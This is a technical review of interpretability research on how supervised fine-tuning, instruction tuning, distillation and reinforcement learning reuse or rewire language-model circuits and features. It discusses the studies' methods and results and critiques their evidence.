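Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives a model a new objective by changing only the training text. It keeps the next-token loss, whereas converting a next-token model to masked prediction changes the loss, the input and usually the attention mask.

To see why, take a context $c$ and let $q(v \mid c)$ be the share of training examples in which the token $v$ comes next. The average gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit $z_v$ is

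$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_\theta(v \mid c) - q(v \mid c).$$

Training lowers the logits of tokens to which the model gives more probability than the target distribution $q$ does, and raises the logits of those to which it gives less. This target comes from web pages and books in pretraining and from the example responses in SFT.

The same gradient at the output can require very different changes inside the network. Suppose a model is given "Which river runs through Cologne?" and assigns the correct answer a probability of only 0.25, because on many web pages another quiz question comes next. If every fine-tuning example answers the question, the gradient on the answer's logit is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The model already has the fact, so training only has to make answering more likely. Now suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to the correct result of 347 + 268 and spreads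 the rest over wrong results. The gradient is again −0.75, but the model needs a better way of adding to get unseen sums right.

### Entity tracking in fine-tuned LLaMA models

In the entity-tracking task that Prakash and colleagues used, a text places seven objects in labelled boxes ("The lamp is in Box K, the drum is in Box T") and ends with a query such as "Box T contains the". The 72-head circuit they found in LLaMA-7B works in four steps:

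1. At the first mention of Box T, five heads collect information about the surrounding phrase.
2. At the second mention, 20 heads pick up this information and extract the object's position in the text.
3. Seven heads carry the position to the last token.
4. At the last token, 40 heads use the position to attend to "drum" and copy it to the output.

Patching supports the last three steps. It showed no clear role for the five heads in step 1, so their description is based on where they attend.

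Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on arithmetic problems. None of the three was fine-tuned on texts about boxes. Goat was trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices, while FLoat's training updated all the weights. Prakash and colleagues also extracted a new 175-head circuit from Goat. The two right-hand columns give each model's accuracy when only one circuit's heads and all the MLPs are active.

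| Model | Whole model | LLaMA's 72 heads | Goat's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 79% |

Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic, is 16 points more accurate than LLaMA on the box task. With only the heads from LLaMA's original circuit active, Goat still scores seven points higher than LLaMA, so part of the gain comes through that circuit and the rest depends on other heads.

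Goat's circuit contains 54 of the 72 heads in LLaMA's circuit. Chance can't explain this overlap, because LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, and random sets of the same sizes, matched step by step, would share only about four. The Jaccard index is only 0.28 because Goat's circuit is much larger. Prakash and colleagues infer that fine-tuning added components to the circuit. But their method has no natural cut-off, and they started with the 90 strongest heads in LLaMA and the 200 strongest in Goat before pruning both sets, so some of the difference in size comes from that choice.

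The additional heads may also not be entirely new. When Prakash and colleagues kept only Goat's 175 heads active in the original LLaMA, its accuracy rose from 66% to 77% without any fine-tuning (top right of the table), about two-thirds of the way to Goat's score. The extra heads must already have been useful for the task. The researchers suspect that LLaMA also has heads that work against the correct answer, and that disabling them helped. If so, much of fine-tuning's effect may have come from changing the balance among existing heads.

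Cross-model patching showed which steps had improved. Inserting the outputs of the step 4 heads from Goat or FLoat into LLaMA raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level, though these heads could simply be carrying a better answer worked out earlier. Patching the step 3 heads also produced a large gain, so some of the improvement arises before the model retrieves the object. LLaMA's later layers could use the patched signals directly, which means that fine-tuning had kept the old way of encoding positions. These results make a strong case that the original mechanism survived, but only for a task absent from the fine-tuning data.

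### A wrapper around an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning on a skill related to one the model already has. They used small transformers and chose the skills themselves, so they knew what each model could do before fine-tuning. In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often a given letter (a, b or c) occurs in a string, and was then fine-tuned to count only b.

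Some of the fine-tuning strings contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could answer correctly by counting a and adding one. Jain and colleagues varied the share of such strings from zero to 100%. They also varied the model's earlier practice at counting b, which was the task in 30% of the pretraining examples for one version and 0.1% for another.

With plenty of earlier practice, the model learned to count b properly, as long as at least some strings ruled out the shortcut. With little practice, it usually succeeded only on strings where the shortcut worked. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If the old skill computes $f(x)$, the fine-tuned model computes

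$$g(f(x)),$$

where $g$ is a small transformation, in this case adding one. In the terms used here, training had repurposed the circuit for counting a.

To check that the old skill was still there, they searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the model's counting of a's. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the skill back and damaged the new one. They also trained a linear probe, a simple predictor that takes the model's activations as input, and in most settings it could still recover the number of a's. The probe did clearly worse only in models that had little earlier practice and were fine-tuned at the higher learning rate, a tenth of the pretraining rate.

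The speed of relearning gives more mixed evidence. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues trained the models to count "a" again. Models with plenty of earlier practice at counting "b" recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those with little practice, which had learned the wrapper, needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count "b" but never "a" needed 4,500, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Recovering a wrapped skill therefore took only about a third fewer steps than learning a new one, so the pruning result is better evidence for wrappers.

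Jain and colleagues also tried to remove a skill from language models trained on simple children's stories. Pretraining taught the models to write stories with plot twists on request, and fine-tuning taught them not to. One fine-tuned model included a twist in 12% of its stories. After 30 steps of training on twists again, this rose to 56%. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so the difference at 30 steps may be only four stories. The loss curves are more convincing, because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached. Fine-tuning seems to have suppressed the ability to write twists without removing it.

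Jain and colleagues also compiled a counting program directly into model weights, which made the attention patterns easy to interpret. After fine-tuning to count b, these models mostly still attended to a. The pattern changed only when the learning rate was high and none of the training strings allowed the shortcut. In that case, a wrapper was not enough to solve the task, and the updates were large enough to produce a different mechanism.

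### Arithmetic that the base model does badly

LLaMA could already track entities fairly well before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such cases make fine-tuning seem to change a model's mechanisms less than it does in practice, because developers often use it to teach a model something it does badly. They chose mathematical tasks on which Pythia-1.4B, a small base model, scored below 50%, and trained it directly on each one.

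| Task | Before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 100 | 46.9% | 97.4% |
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 500 | 9.9% | 69.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 98.6% |

They extracted a circuit at each checkpoint with EAP-IG, keeping the top 5% of edges. Even before fine-tuning, these circuits reproduced most of the model's behaviour, with faithfulness above 80% on most tasks. When a model gives mostly wrong answers, a faithful circuit reproduces those too. They were therefore comparing a poor method of doing arithmetic with a good one, whereas Prakash and colleagues compared two versions of a method that worked.

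To measure change, Wang and colleagues counted the nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next. With $s_{t \to t+1}$ as that number and $S_0$ as the size of the original circuit, the change rate over $n$ intervals is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \frac{s_{t \to t+1}}{S_0}.$$

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes, and changes became rarer as accuracy improved. Most of the added and removed edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. Kong and colleagues found the opposite for Countdown in Dream. The contrast makes sense because SFT doesn't change the attention mask, so the early layers can keep collecting the same information from earlier tokens. The difference between edges and nodes was the same with full fine-tuning as with LoRA, and it also held in two larger models.

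Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components. However, edges would probably change faster than nodes even if the changes were random. Pythia-1.4B has about 231,000 edges, by the same counting method that gives GPT-2 small 32,491, but only about 410 nodes. A circuit with 5% of the edges has roughly 11,600, so each node is an endpoint of more than 50 of them on average. If a node belongs to the circuit as long as it has at least one edge there, it leaves only after losing all of them, whereas an edge leaves as soon as its score drops below the cut-off. An edge near the cut-off can also leave and return several times, and each move adds to the change rate even if the final circuit is the same as the first.

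A training method based on the edge changes provides better evidence that they matter. Wang and colleagues gave larger LoRA matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most. This version reached 82.7% on addition and subtraction up to 300, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the larger matrices, and 92.2% on number sequences, compared with 81.7%. The edge changes evidently help identify layers where extra capacity is useful. But for most tasks the selected layers also had a higher learning rate, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether the random layers did too.

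### Does a weak start explain the rewiring?

Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier studies to the model's starting ability. This is plausible, but their experiment also differs from Prakash's in other ways. They fine-tuned on the task they analysed, while Goat was never trained on the box task. They also counted changed edges, while Prakash and colleagues compared sets of attention heads. The two studies largely agree about nodes, since Wang and colleagues also found that the circuits had similar nodes before and after fine-tuning.

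Both results could hold in a single model, Goat. It learned arithmetic from fine-tuning, but Prakash and colleagues examined only its box circuit, so its arithmetic circuit may have changed as much as Pythia's did. Comparing the arithmetic circuits of LLaMA and Goat with the same method used for the boxes would separate the effect of the task from the effects of the model and the measurement.

The addition and subtraction tasks could test the effect of starting ability more directly, because they require the same operations but the base model's accuracy falls from 47% to 10% as the numbers get larger. If low starting accuracy causes rewiring, edges should change most on the hardest version. Wang and colleagues do not compare change rates with starting accuracy in this way. The comparison would also need equal training, and they trained on the easiest version for two passes through the data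 and on the others for four. They also have no control task on which Pythia already did well.

They also did not test the fine-tuned model with only the old circuit active, the test that gave Prakash and colleagues their clearest result. If Pythia's original edges could support most of its new accuracy, much of the apparent rewiring would be edges shifting slightly across the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit. Otherwise, the model would need the new edges to reach that accuracy.

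Of the three groups, only Jain and colleagues controlled how much training a model had on the target task before fine-tuning. Models with little training in counting b usually adapted the circuit for counting a, because the shortcut made that sufficient. These results do not support a simple rule that little earlier training leads to a new circuit.

Even a skill that is almost absent at the start can draw on existing connections. Wang and colleagues tested Pythia on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, where it scored 0.9% before fine-tuning. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the circuit for multiplication and division. The merged circuit shared 470 of its top 1,000 edges with the circuit for two-step problems. The two simpler circuits shared 357 with each other, so arithmetic circuits have a lot in common anyway, but the merged circuit matched the two-step circuit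 more closely. The new skill seems to come at least partly from combining connections that simpler arithmetic also uses.

### Features that seem to appear only after chat training

Instruction tuning is SFT on a wide range of requests paired with good responses. It turns a base model, which continues text, into a chat model that responds to requests. Because it affects many behaviours at once, researchers often compare the two models' features instead of tracing one circuit at a time.

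Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 to compare the features of a base model with those of its fine-tuned version. Some features had a direction of almost zero length in the base model, and the researchers suggested that fine-tuning had created these concepts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that most of the apparently new features were artefacts of the method.

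The cause is the penalty that keeps features sparse. For a feature with activation $f$ and directions $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{chat}}$ in the two models, the penalty is proportional to

$$f\left(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

This can produce a false chat-only feature in two ways. One is by shrinking weak directions to zero. Suppose a concept has strength $a$ in the base model, and the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the penalty. For a fixed $f$, the best length for the base direction is $(a - \lambda/2)/f$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$.

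The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two features that are active together, one for each model, instead of one feature with a direction in both. The penalty is the same either way, so nothing in training favors the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind, in which a supposedly chat-only feature and a base-only feature had exactly the same direction.

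To identify false chat-only features, they measured how well each one's chat direction accounts for the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f(x_i)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2.$$

Dividing this value by the chat model's equivalent gives a ratio near zero for a truly chat-specific feature and near one for a feature equally present in both models. Computing separate ratios for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 features that the original method classified as chat-only failed these tests.

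Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. Shortening a feature's base direction no longer lowers the training loss, and a pair of duplicate features counts as two toward the limit instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed, including one for false statements by the user, one for requests to rewrite text, and several related to refusal. Another responds to questions about personal experience. It is nearly four times as active when the user asks about a time the model was scared as when the user asks about times people are scared.

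To test whether these features affect behaviour, they added the features to the base model's middle-layer activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. They took the 3,176 features with the largest difference in length between the two directions and split them in half. Near the start of the response, the more chat-specific half removed 50% of the divergence and the other half only 6%. The same ranking was useless with the original crosscoder. Over full responses, adding all the features of either crosscoder removed only 59% of the divergence, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much. The features therefore describe the start of a response better than the rest of it.

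Even the features that pass may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that has become active on different text. Their experiment also used the chat model's later layers, which fine-tuning had changed, so it doesn't show how the base model's later layers would respond.

About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the special tokens that mark where a user's message or a reply begins and ends. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone brought the output about as close to the chat model's normal output as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. Ordinary web text rarely contains these tokens, so pretraining does little to develop features for them. Much of what instruction tuning adds may therefore be a response to new input, with older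 mechanisms still producing most of the reply.

### Knowledge and truthfulness in chat models

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Hongzhe Du and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from several families with their post-trained versions. It found that post-training did not change where the models store facts, but adapted the existing representations of those facts and developed new ones. A circuit study that looked only at locations would classify this knowledge as preserved and miss the changes in how the model encodes it.

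Hongzhe Du and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. It is very similar in the base and post-trained models, and the base model's direction can also steer the post-trained model. The steering result is stronger evidence of reuse than similarity alone, because it shows that the old direction still affects the later model. The direction for refusal changed more and transferred less well. The models also differed in confidence, but Du and colleagues could not trace this to entropy neurons, which adjust how widely a model spreads its probabilities.

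The truthfulness result fits the earlier example of the river. A base model has to represent whether a statement is true to predict the text of encyclopedias, arguments and corrections. A chat model can use the same information to answer questions, so instruction tuning puts little pressure on the model to learn a second representation of truth.

### What separates reuse from new wiring

In the clearest cases of reuse, the network already had a computation that needed only a small adjustment to lower the new loss. Jain's models could count occurrences of a and add one, and chat models could use an existing direction for truth. Fine-tuning produced new wiring when a small adjustment was not enough, as when Jain's compiled models had no shortcut and were trained at a high learning rate. Wang's arithmetic tasks are probably another example of new wiring, but the evidence is weaker. The box circuit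 differs from both groups because nothing in the fine-tuning data required it to change.

Starting accuracy is only a rough guide to whether a small adjustment will be enough. A base model can score badly because it can't compute the answer, or because it computes the answer internally but doesn't output it in the required form. Wang and colleagues prompted Pythia to give only the final answer. A base model may not follow that instruction, so some of Pythia's errors may have had little to do with arithmetic.

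A linear probe could distinguish these possibilities before any fine-tuning. If it can recover the correct sum from the base model's activations, for sums outside the probe's training data, fine-tuning may only need to connect that result to the output. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) builds on this kind of reuse by updating only selected parts of the network to improve mathematical reasoning. If the probe fails on sums where the model also fails, there may be no finished result to amplify, and fine-tuning would have to add or reorganise the steps that produce it.

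## Reinforcement learning and training on reasoning traces

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers train such models by RL with a reward for correct answers, or by distillation, which is SFT on traces from a stronger reasoning model. Distillation can teach a model to write text that it would never have produced itself. RL only raises or lowers the probability of responses that the model has just sampled, so it can only reinforce successes the model has already had.

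For this reason, some researchers argue that RL only elicits existing mechanisms, meaning that it makes the model use them more often. Others argue that it can build new ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, calls the debate unresolved. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, then

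$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A problem that a model has a 2% chance of solving per attempt looks unsolvable after a single failure, but the model has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If the original model can solve with 64 attempts what the RL model solves with one, RL has made an existing ability more reliable.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems that it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition leaves RL almost nothing to add, because a language model gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the sampling method discards unlikely tokens, the model will eventually produce any solution that fits the length limit. Whether RL has added a skill therefore depends on how many attempts count as reasonable. Pass@k also does not show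 which components produced an answer.

### A small change near the output

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 600 steps. They rewarded a response only if its answer was correct and inside a prescribed wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. They tracked a fixed set of SAE features across 13 checkpoints.

The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20 and 0.060 at layer 27, the final layer. Some growth with depth is inevitable, because the residual stream carries every earlier change forward, but the largest drift more than triples over the last seven layers. The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. Those that weakened respond to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text.

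These measurements cover only part of the model's activity. The SAE leaves about half of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the main drift figures come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning.

To test whether the stronger features cause the improvement, Du and colleagues added their directions to the original model at layer 27.

| Model | Correct in any format | Uses the wrapper | Correct and in the wrapper |
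|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.275 | 0.092 | 0.050 |
| Original, steered | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.192 |
| After RL | 0.308 | 0.533 | 0.175 |

The reported confidence intervals match a test of 120 problems, which implies that RL raised the number of correct answers in the wrapper from 6 to 21, and steering raised it to 23. When answers count regardless of format, RL raised the number correct from 33 to 37 and steering raised it to 40, both within sampling error. Du and colleagues report that steering recovers about 80% of RL's gain, but these figures give more than 100%. Whichever figure is right, most of what steering recovered was the use of the wrapper. The original model already had directions that could produce this behavior, and 600 steps of RL mostly strengthened them.

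Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the examples raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after RL without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. Prompting produced a gain nearly as large as RL's on GSM8K but only about a third as large on MATH-500, where any new mechanism would be most likely to appear.

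### Longer training and features that stay active

Du and colleagues also checked whether RL had taught a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. They took 29 GSM8K problems that another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved 23.5% of them on a single random attempt, 78% within eight attempts and all 29 within 64. However, a model that already succeeds on almost one attempt in four hardly needs a new skill to improve, so this test was unlikely to detect one.

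In the main experiment, progress had levelled off because the training schedule had reduced the learning rate. When Du and colleagues resumed training at a constant rate for another 2,000 steps, accuracy in any format reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the original model. If this test also had 120 problems, that is 13 more correct answers, a gain that chance could almost explain. The evidence is clearer that features related to formatting changed before those related to reasoning. About 86% of the total strengthening of features took place in the first 50 steps, mostly in formatting features.

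Switching off a small set of arithmetic features after RL lowered accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500. Switching off a set of formatting features changed accuracy by at most 0.008. The RL-trained model therefore needs the arithmetic features for its full accuracy, and the original model already has them. But holding them at a chosen strength in the original model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from RL.

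Du and colleagues found that these features stay active throughout a solution in the RL model but fade in the original. The important change may be in whatever keeps them active, which could be a new circuit or an old one that now receives a stronger signal. Feature strengths alone aren't enough to tell which.

One of their longer runs shows how narrow the effects of RL can be. The model's responses to training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because it had learned to give only the answer. On other problems it still wrote full solutions, and the arithmetic features remained stable. Results from the training problems alone would have suggested that the model had lost its ability to write out solutions.

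Du and colleagues designed a synthetic benchmark to test directly whether RL can create a new feature. They know the benchmark's relevant features in advance. They report no results from it, so their study doesn't answer the question.

### An old direction with a new effect

Reasoning models often backtrack, abandoning one line of reasoning and trying another, typically after writing "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied where this behaviour comes from in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The second model learned to reason by SFT on another model's traces, so the study is evidence about SFT and not about RL.

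The reasoning model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran both models on these same traces. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking event and subtracted the average over the traces as a whole:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar{h}_{\text{all}}.$$

The two models' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either vector to the reasoning model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base-derived vector doesn't directly raise the logit of "Wait", so later layers must turn it into backtracking. Fine-tuning therefore repurposed a direction the base model already had.

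The result shows that this is possible in one model, and the vector only partly explains backtracking. The vector is active across much of the text, including where no backtracking follows, and some backtracking occurs without it. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, but less than the vector did.

The base model's failure to backtrack might also depend on context. Its steering vector came from traces that contained many corrections, and in such text, representing an approaching correction helps a model predict the next token. Steering the base model partway through a trace that has already backtracked twice would test whether it lacks the later steps of the mechanism.

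*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) provides some evidence that fine-tuning adds to those later steps. It uses a crosscoder to find features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Many of these features exist in both the base and the reasoning model, but a substantial number appear only in the reasoning model. Steering with some of them makes the model restart its reasoning or move to a final answer. However, crosscoders can make shared features look exclusive to the fine-tuned model, as Minder and colleagues showed for chat models. If the features really are new, they fit Ward's account well, since they could take an old direction as input.

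### Steering a base model to reason

If RL only elicits reasoning, steering should be able to make a base model reason without any training. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Their method has three steps:

1. They train a very small SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. This sorts its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result.
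2. For each kind of step, they train a vector that makes the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's next token when they add it to the base model's activations.
3. To solve a new problem, both models predict each token. If they agree, that token becomes part of the solution. If they disagree, the SAE picks a kind of step from the reasoning model's activations, and the base model chooses the token with the matching vector added.

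The table shows how much of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model this closed, for six of the nine pairs.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
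| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

On average, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the four RL models. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distilled models, but this seems to include QwQ, and the four distilled pairs alone average about 8%. The three 32-billion-parameter models are the fairest comparison because they share a base model and have similar final scores. On MATH-500, steering recovered 60% of the gap for the RL model and 15% for the distilled one.

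Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation changes the steps themselves. This contrast is convincing, and the result from Ward and colleagues fits it. They found the backtracking direction in R1-Distill-Llama 8B, a distilled model, and in both studies steering failed to turn its base model into a reasoning model.

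The claim that RL teaches only timing is harder to accept. On the harder tests, recovery falls to about half for the two larger RL models, where RL also helped most. For the largest, steering raised MATH-500 accuracy from 61.1% to 81.8%, still 14 points below the RL model. The RL model also ran alongside the base model throughout and chose when to steer it and toward what kind of step. To tell where the base model was about to go wrong, the RL model had to do some of the reasoning itself.

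In control experiments on two of the RL pairs, steering with a random kind of step recovered 20% to 28% of the gap, and random vectors made the base model worse. The recovery therefore depends on both the vectors and the RL model's control over which ones are used. If RL builds that control, it has added a new mechanism to the old ones, and "elicitation" is too simple a description even when the base model could already perform every individual step.

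### Attention heads that appear during training

Park and colleagues looked for new components directly, using EAP-IG to extract circuits from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its distilled counterpart, and versions they trained with SFT or the RL method GRPO. The original model's circuit for competition problems had 56 attention heads. Distillation added 32 heads, SFT on a public set of reasoning traces added 34, and GRPO on problems from the same set added 19.

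About two-thirds of the original heads, roughly 37, remained after distillation. Together with the 32 new heads, they form a circuit of about 69 of the model's 336 heads. A random set of 69 would contain only 11 or 12 of the original heads, so the overlap is far greater than chance. Park and colleagues reasonably infer that distillation extends the old circuit without replacing it.

To test whether the new heads do the reasoning, Park and colleagues set the outputs of 5 to 10 heads to zero. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

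| Heads removed from the distilled model | AIME 2024 (1.5B) | GPQA (1.5B) | AMC (1.5B) | AIME 2024 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 18.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 |
| New reasoning heads | 26.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 | 53.3 |
| Heads found only in the original circuit | 30.0 | 12.1 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

Park and colleagues cite the fall in AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 26.6 when the new heads are removed as evidence that these heads are important for reasoning. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the fall amounts to one problem. In the same model, removing heads from the original circuit lowered GPQA and AMC scores more than removing the new heads did. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the new heads raised the AIME score by four problems. A gentler test, which replaced each head's output with its average, also showed no clear difference between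 the groups. It lowered the smaller model's AMC score from about 60 to about 50 whether it was applied to the new heads or the original ones.

The way Park and colleagues found the heads may explain these results. To extract the reasoning model's circuit, they contrasted prompts that contain the same problem but begin the response in two different styles, for example "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine". EAP-IG would therefore miss a head that works only on the mathematics. The heads that score highest could be those that recognise or continue a style of writing.

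SFT and GRPO also differed in how the circuits changed over time. Under SFT, about half of the new heads had appeared by step 100, and most of them stayed. Under GRPO, heads joined and left the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which RL tries out heads and drops those that don't help. However, SFT used a learning rate 40 times higher, and larger updates alone could push heads more firmly into a circuit. Some of the changes under GRPO may also be noise around the cut-off. Repeating the extraction on a single checkpoint would show whether they are.

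Park and colleagues took attention heads that had appeared during GRPO on GSM8K and changed their strength in the original model. Increasing it by 30% raised accuracy on MATH from 56.0% to 60.2%, but halving it raised accuracy further, to 63.0%. Both changes lowered the AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%. If the heads simply helped with mathematics, strengthening and weakening them should have opposite effects, so these results give little support to the idea that GRPO selected them for their usefulness.

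The heads that appeared under SFT may not be new in function either. Removing them reduced scores on AIME, AMC and MATH to almost zero, but the scores listed for comparison are the original model's, which suggests that Park and colleagues removed the heads from that model. If so, the model already depended on these heads before SFT, and training only made them more prominent in the contrast between styles.

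In Llama-3.2-1B, which is worse at mathematics than the Qwen model, GRPO added many more heads to the circuit after step 500. This fits the idea that RL changes more when the starting model is weaker, but Park and colleagues present the link as a correlation, and the two models differ in other ways.

### How much of a circuit SFT and RL keep

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared the two kinds of training on science questions. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and used differential binary masking to find circuits. This method gives each attention head $h$ a mask $m_h$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the head's normal output with its output on an altered question:

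$$\tilde{a}_h = (1 - m_h)\,a_h^{\text{normal}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}.$$

Training adjusts the masks so that the model gives the answer to the altered question with as few heads changed as possible. Heads whose masks end up near 1 form the circuit.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Original heads kept | Kept by a random set of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 of 576 | | |
| After SFT | 265 | 52% | 46% |
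| After RL | 296 | 68% | 51% |

RL kept 16 percentage points more of the original circuit than SFT did. About five of those points are due to the RL circuit's larger size, and the rest reflect a real difference between the two circuits. SFT's overlap with the original circuit exceeds chance by only six points, or about 18 heads, while RL's exceeds it by 17 points, or about 50 heads. Even RL's overlap is only a third of the way from chance to complete retention.

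The comparison does not include the overlap between repeated extractions from the original model. That overlap could be low, because the method selects about half of all heads and many may be near the selection cutoff. If so, the 68% figure understates how much of the circuit RL preserved.

The order of training also complicates the comparison. Rojas Nunez and colleagues trained the RL model from the SFT model, so the experiment compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL. The RL model could keep more of the original circuit than the SFT model only if RL restored heads that SFT had removed. They suggest this can happen, because in one run the share of original heads kept rose from 69.8% after the first pass through the data to 72.5% after the second. But they also show both kinds of training starting from 100% retention, which isn't possible for a run that begins with an SFT model.

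Rojas Nunez and colleagues propose that the RL model forgot less of what it could do before because it kept more of the circuit, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's. But they extracted the circuits using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task. The abilities that could have been forgotten were common-sense reasoning, following instructions and writing code, and the heads that support them may have changed more or less than the chemistry heads. The study also covers only one model and reports no repeated training runs. Its results are consistent with Venhoff's steering results, but they are weak evidence that RL preserves mechanisms better than SFT.

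Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after a final stage of training. They estimated the importance of every connection between layers while the models solved problems that both versions could solve. Over the opening part of DeepSeek-Math's solutions, RL raised the average importance by 19% on the MATH dataset but lowered it slightly on College Math. In a Mistral model, PPO, another RL method, raised it on both datasets. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of better and worse responses, had no consistent effect.

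Importance also tended to be spread more evenly across the connections after RL. This suggests that RL engages more of the network, but the averages don't reveal whether the additional connections are new or were already weakly active.

### Skills that the original model almost never shows

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) make the best case that RL builds new skills. They pretrained a small transformer on an invented system of replacement rules, so they knew exactly what the model had seen. With the rules ae → c and bc → a, for example, the string bae becomes bc and then a. Pretraining covered only single replacements. RL then trained the model to reduce long strings to one symbol, with a reward that depended on the final symbol and the format but not on whether each step was valid.

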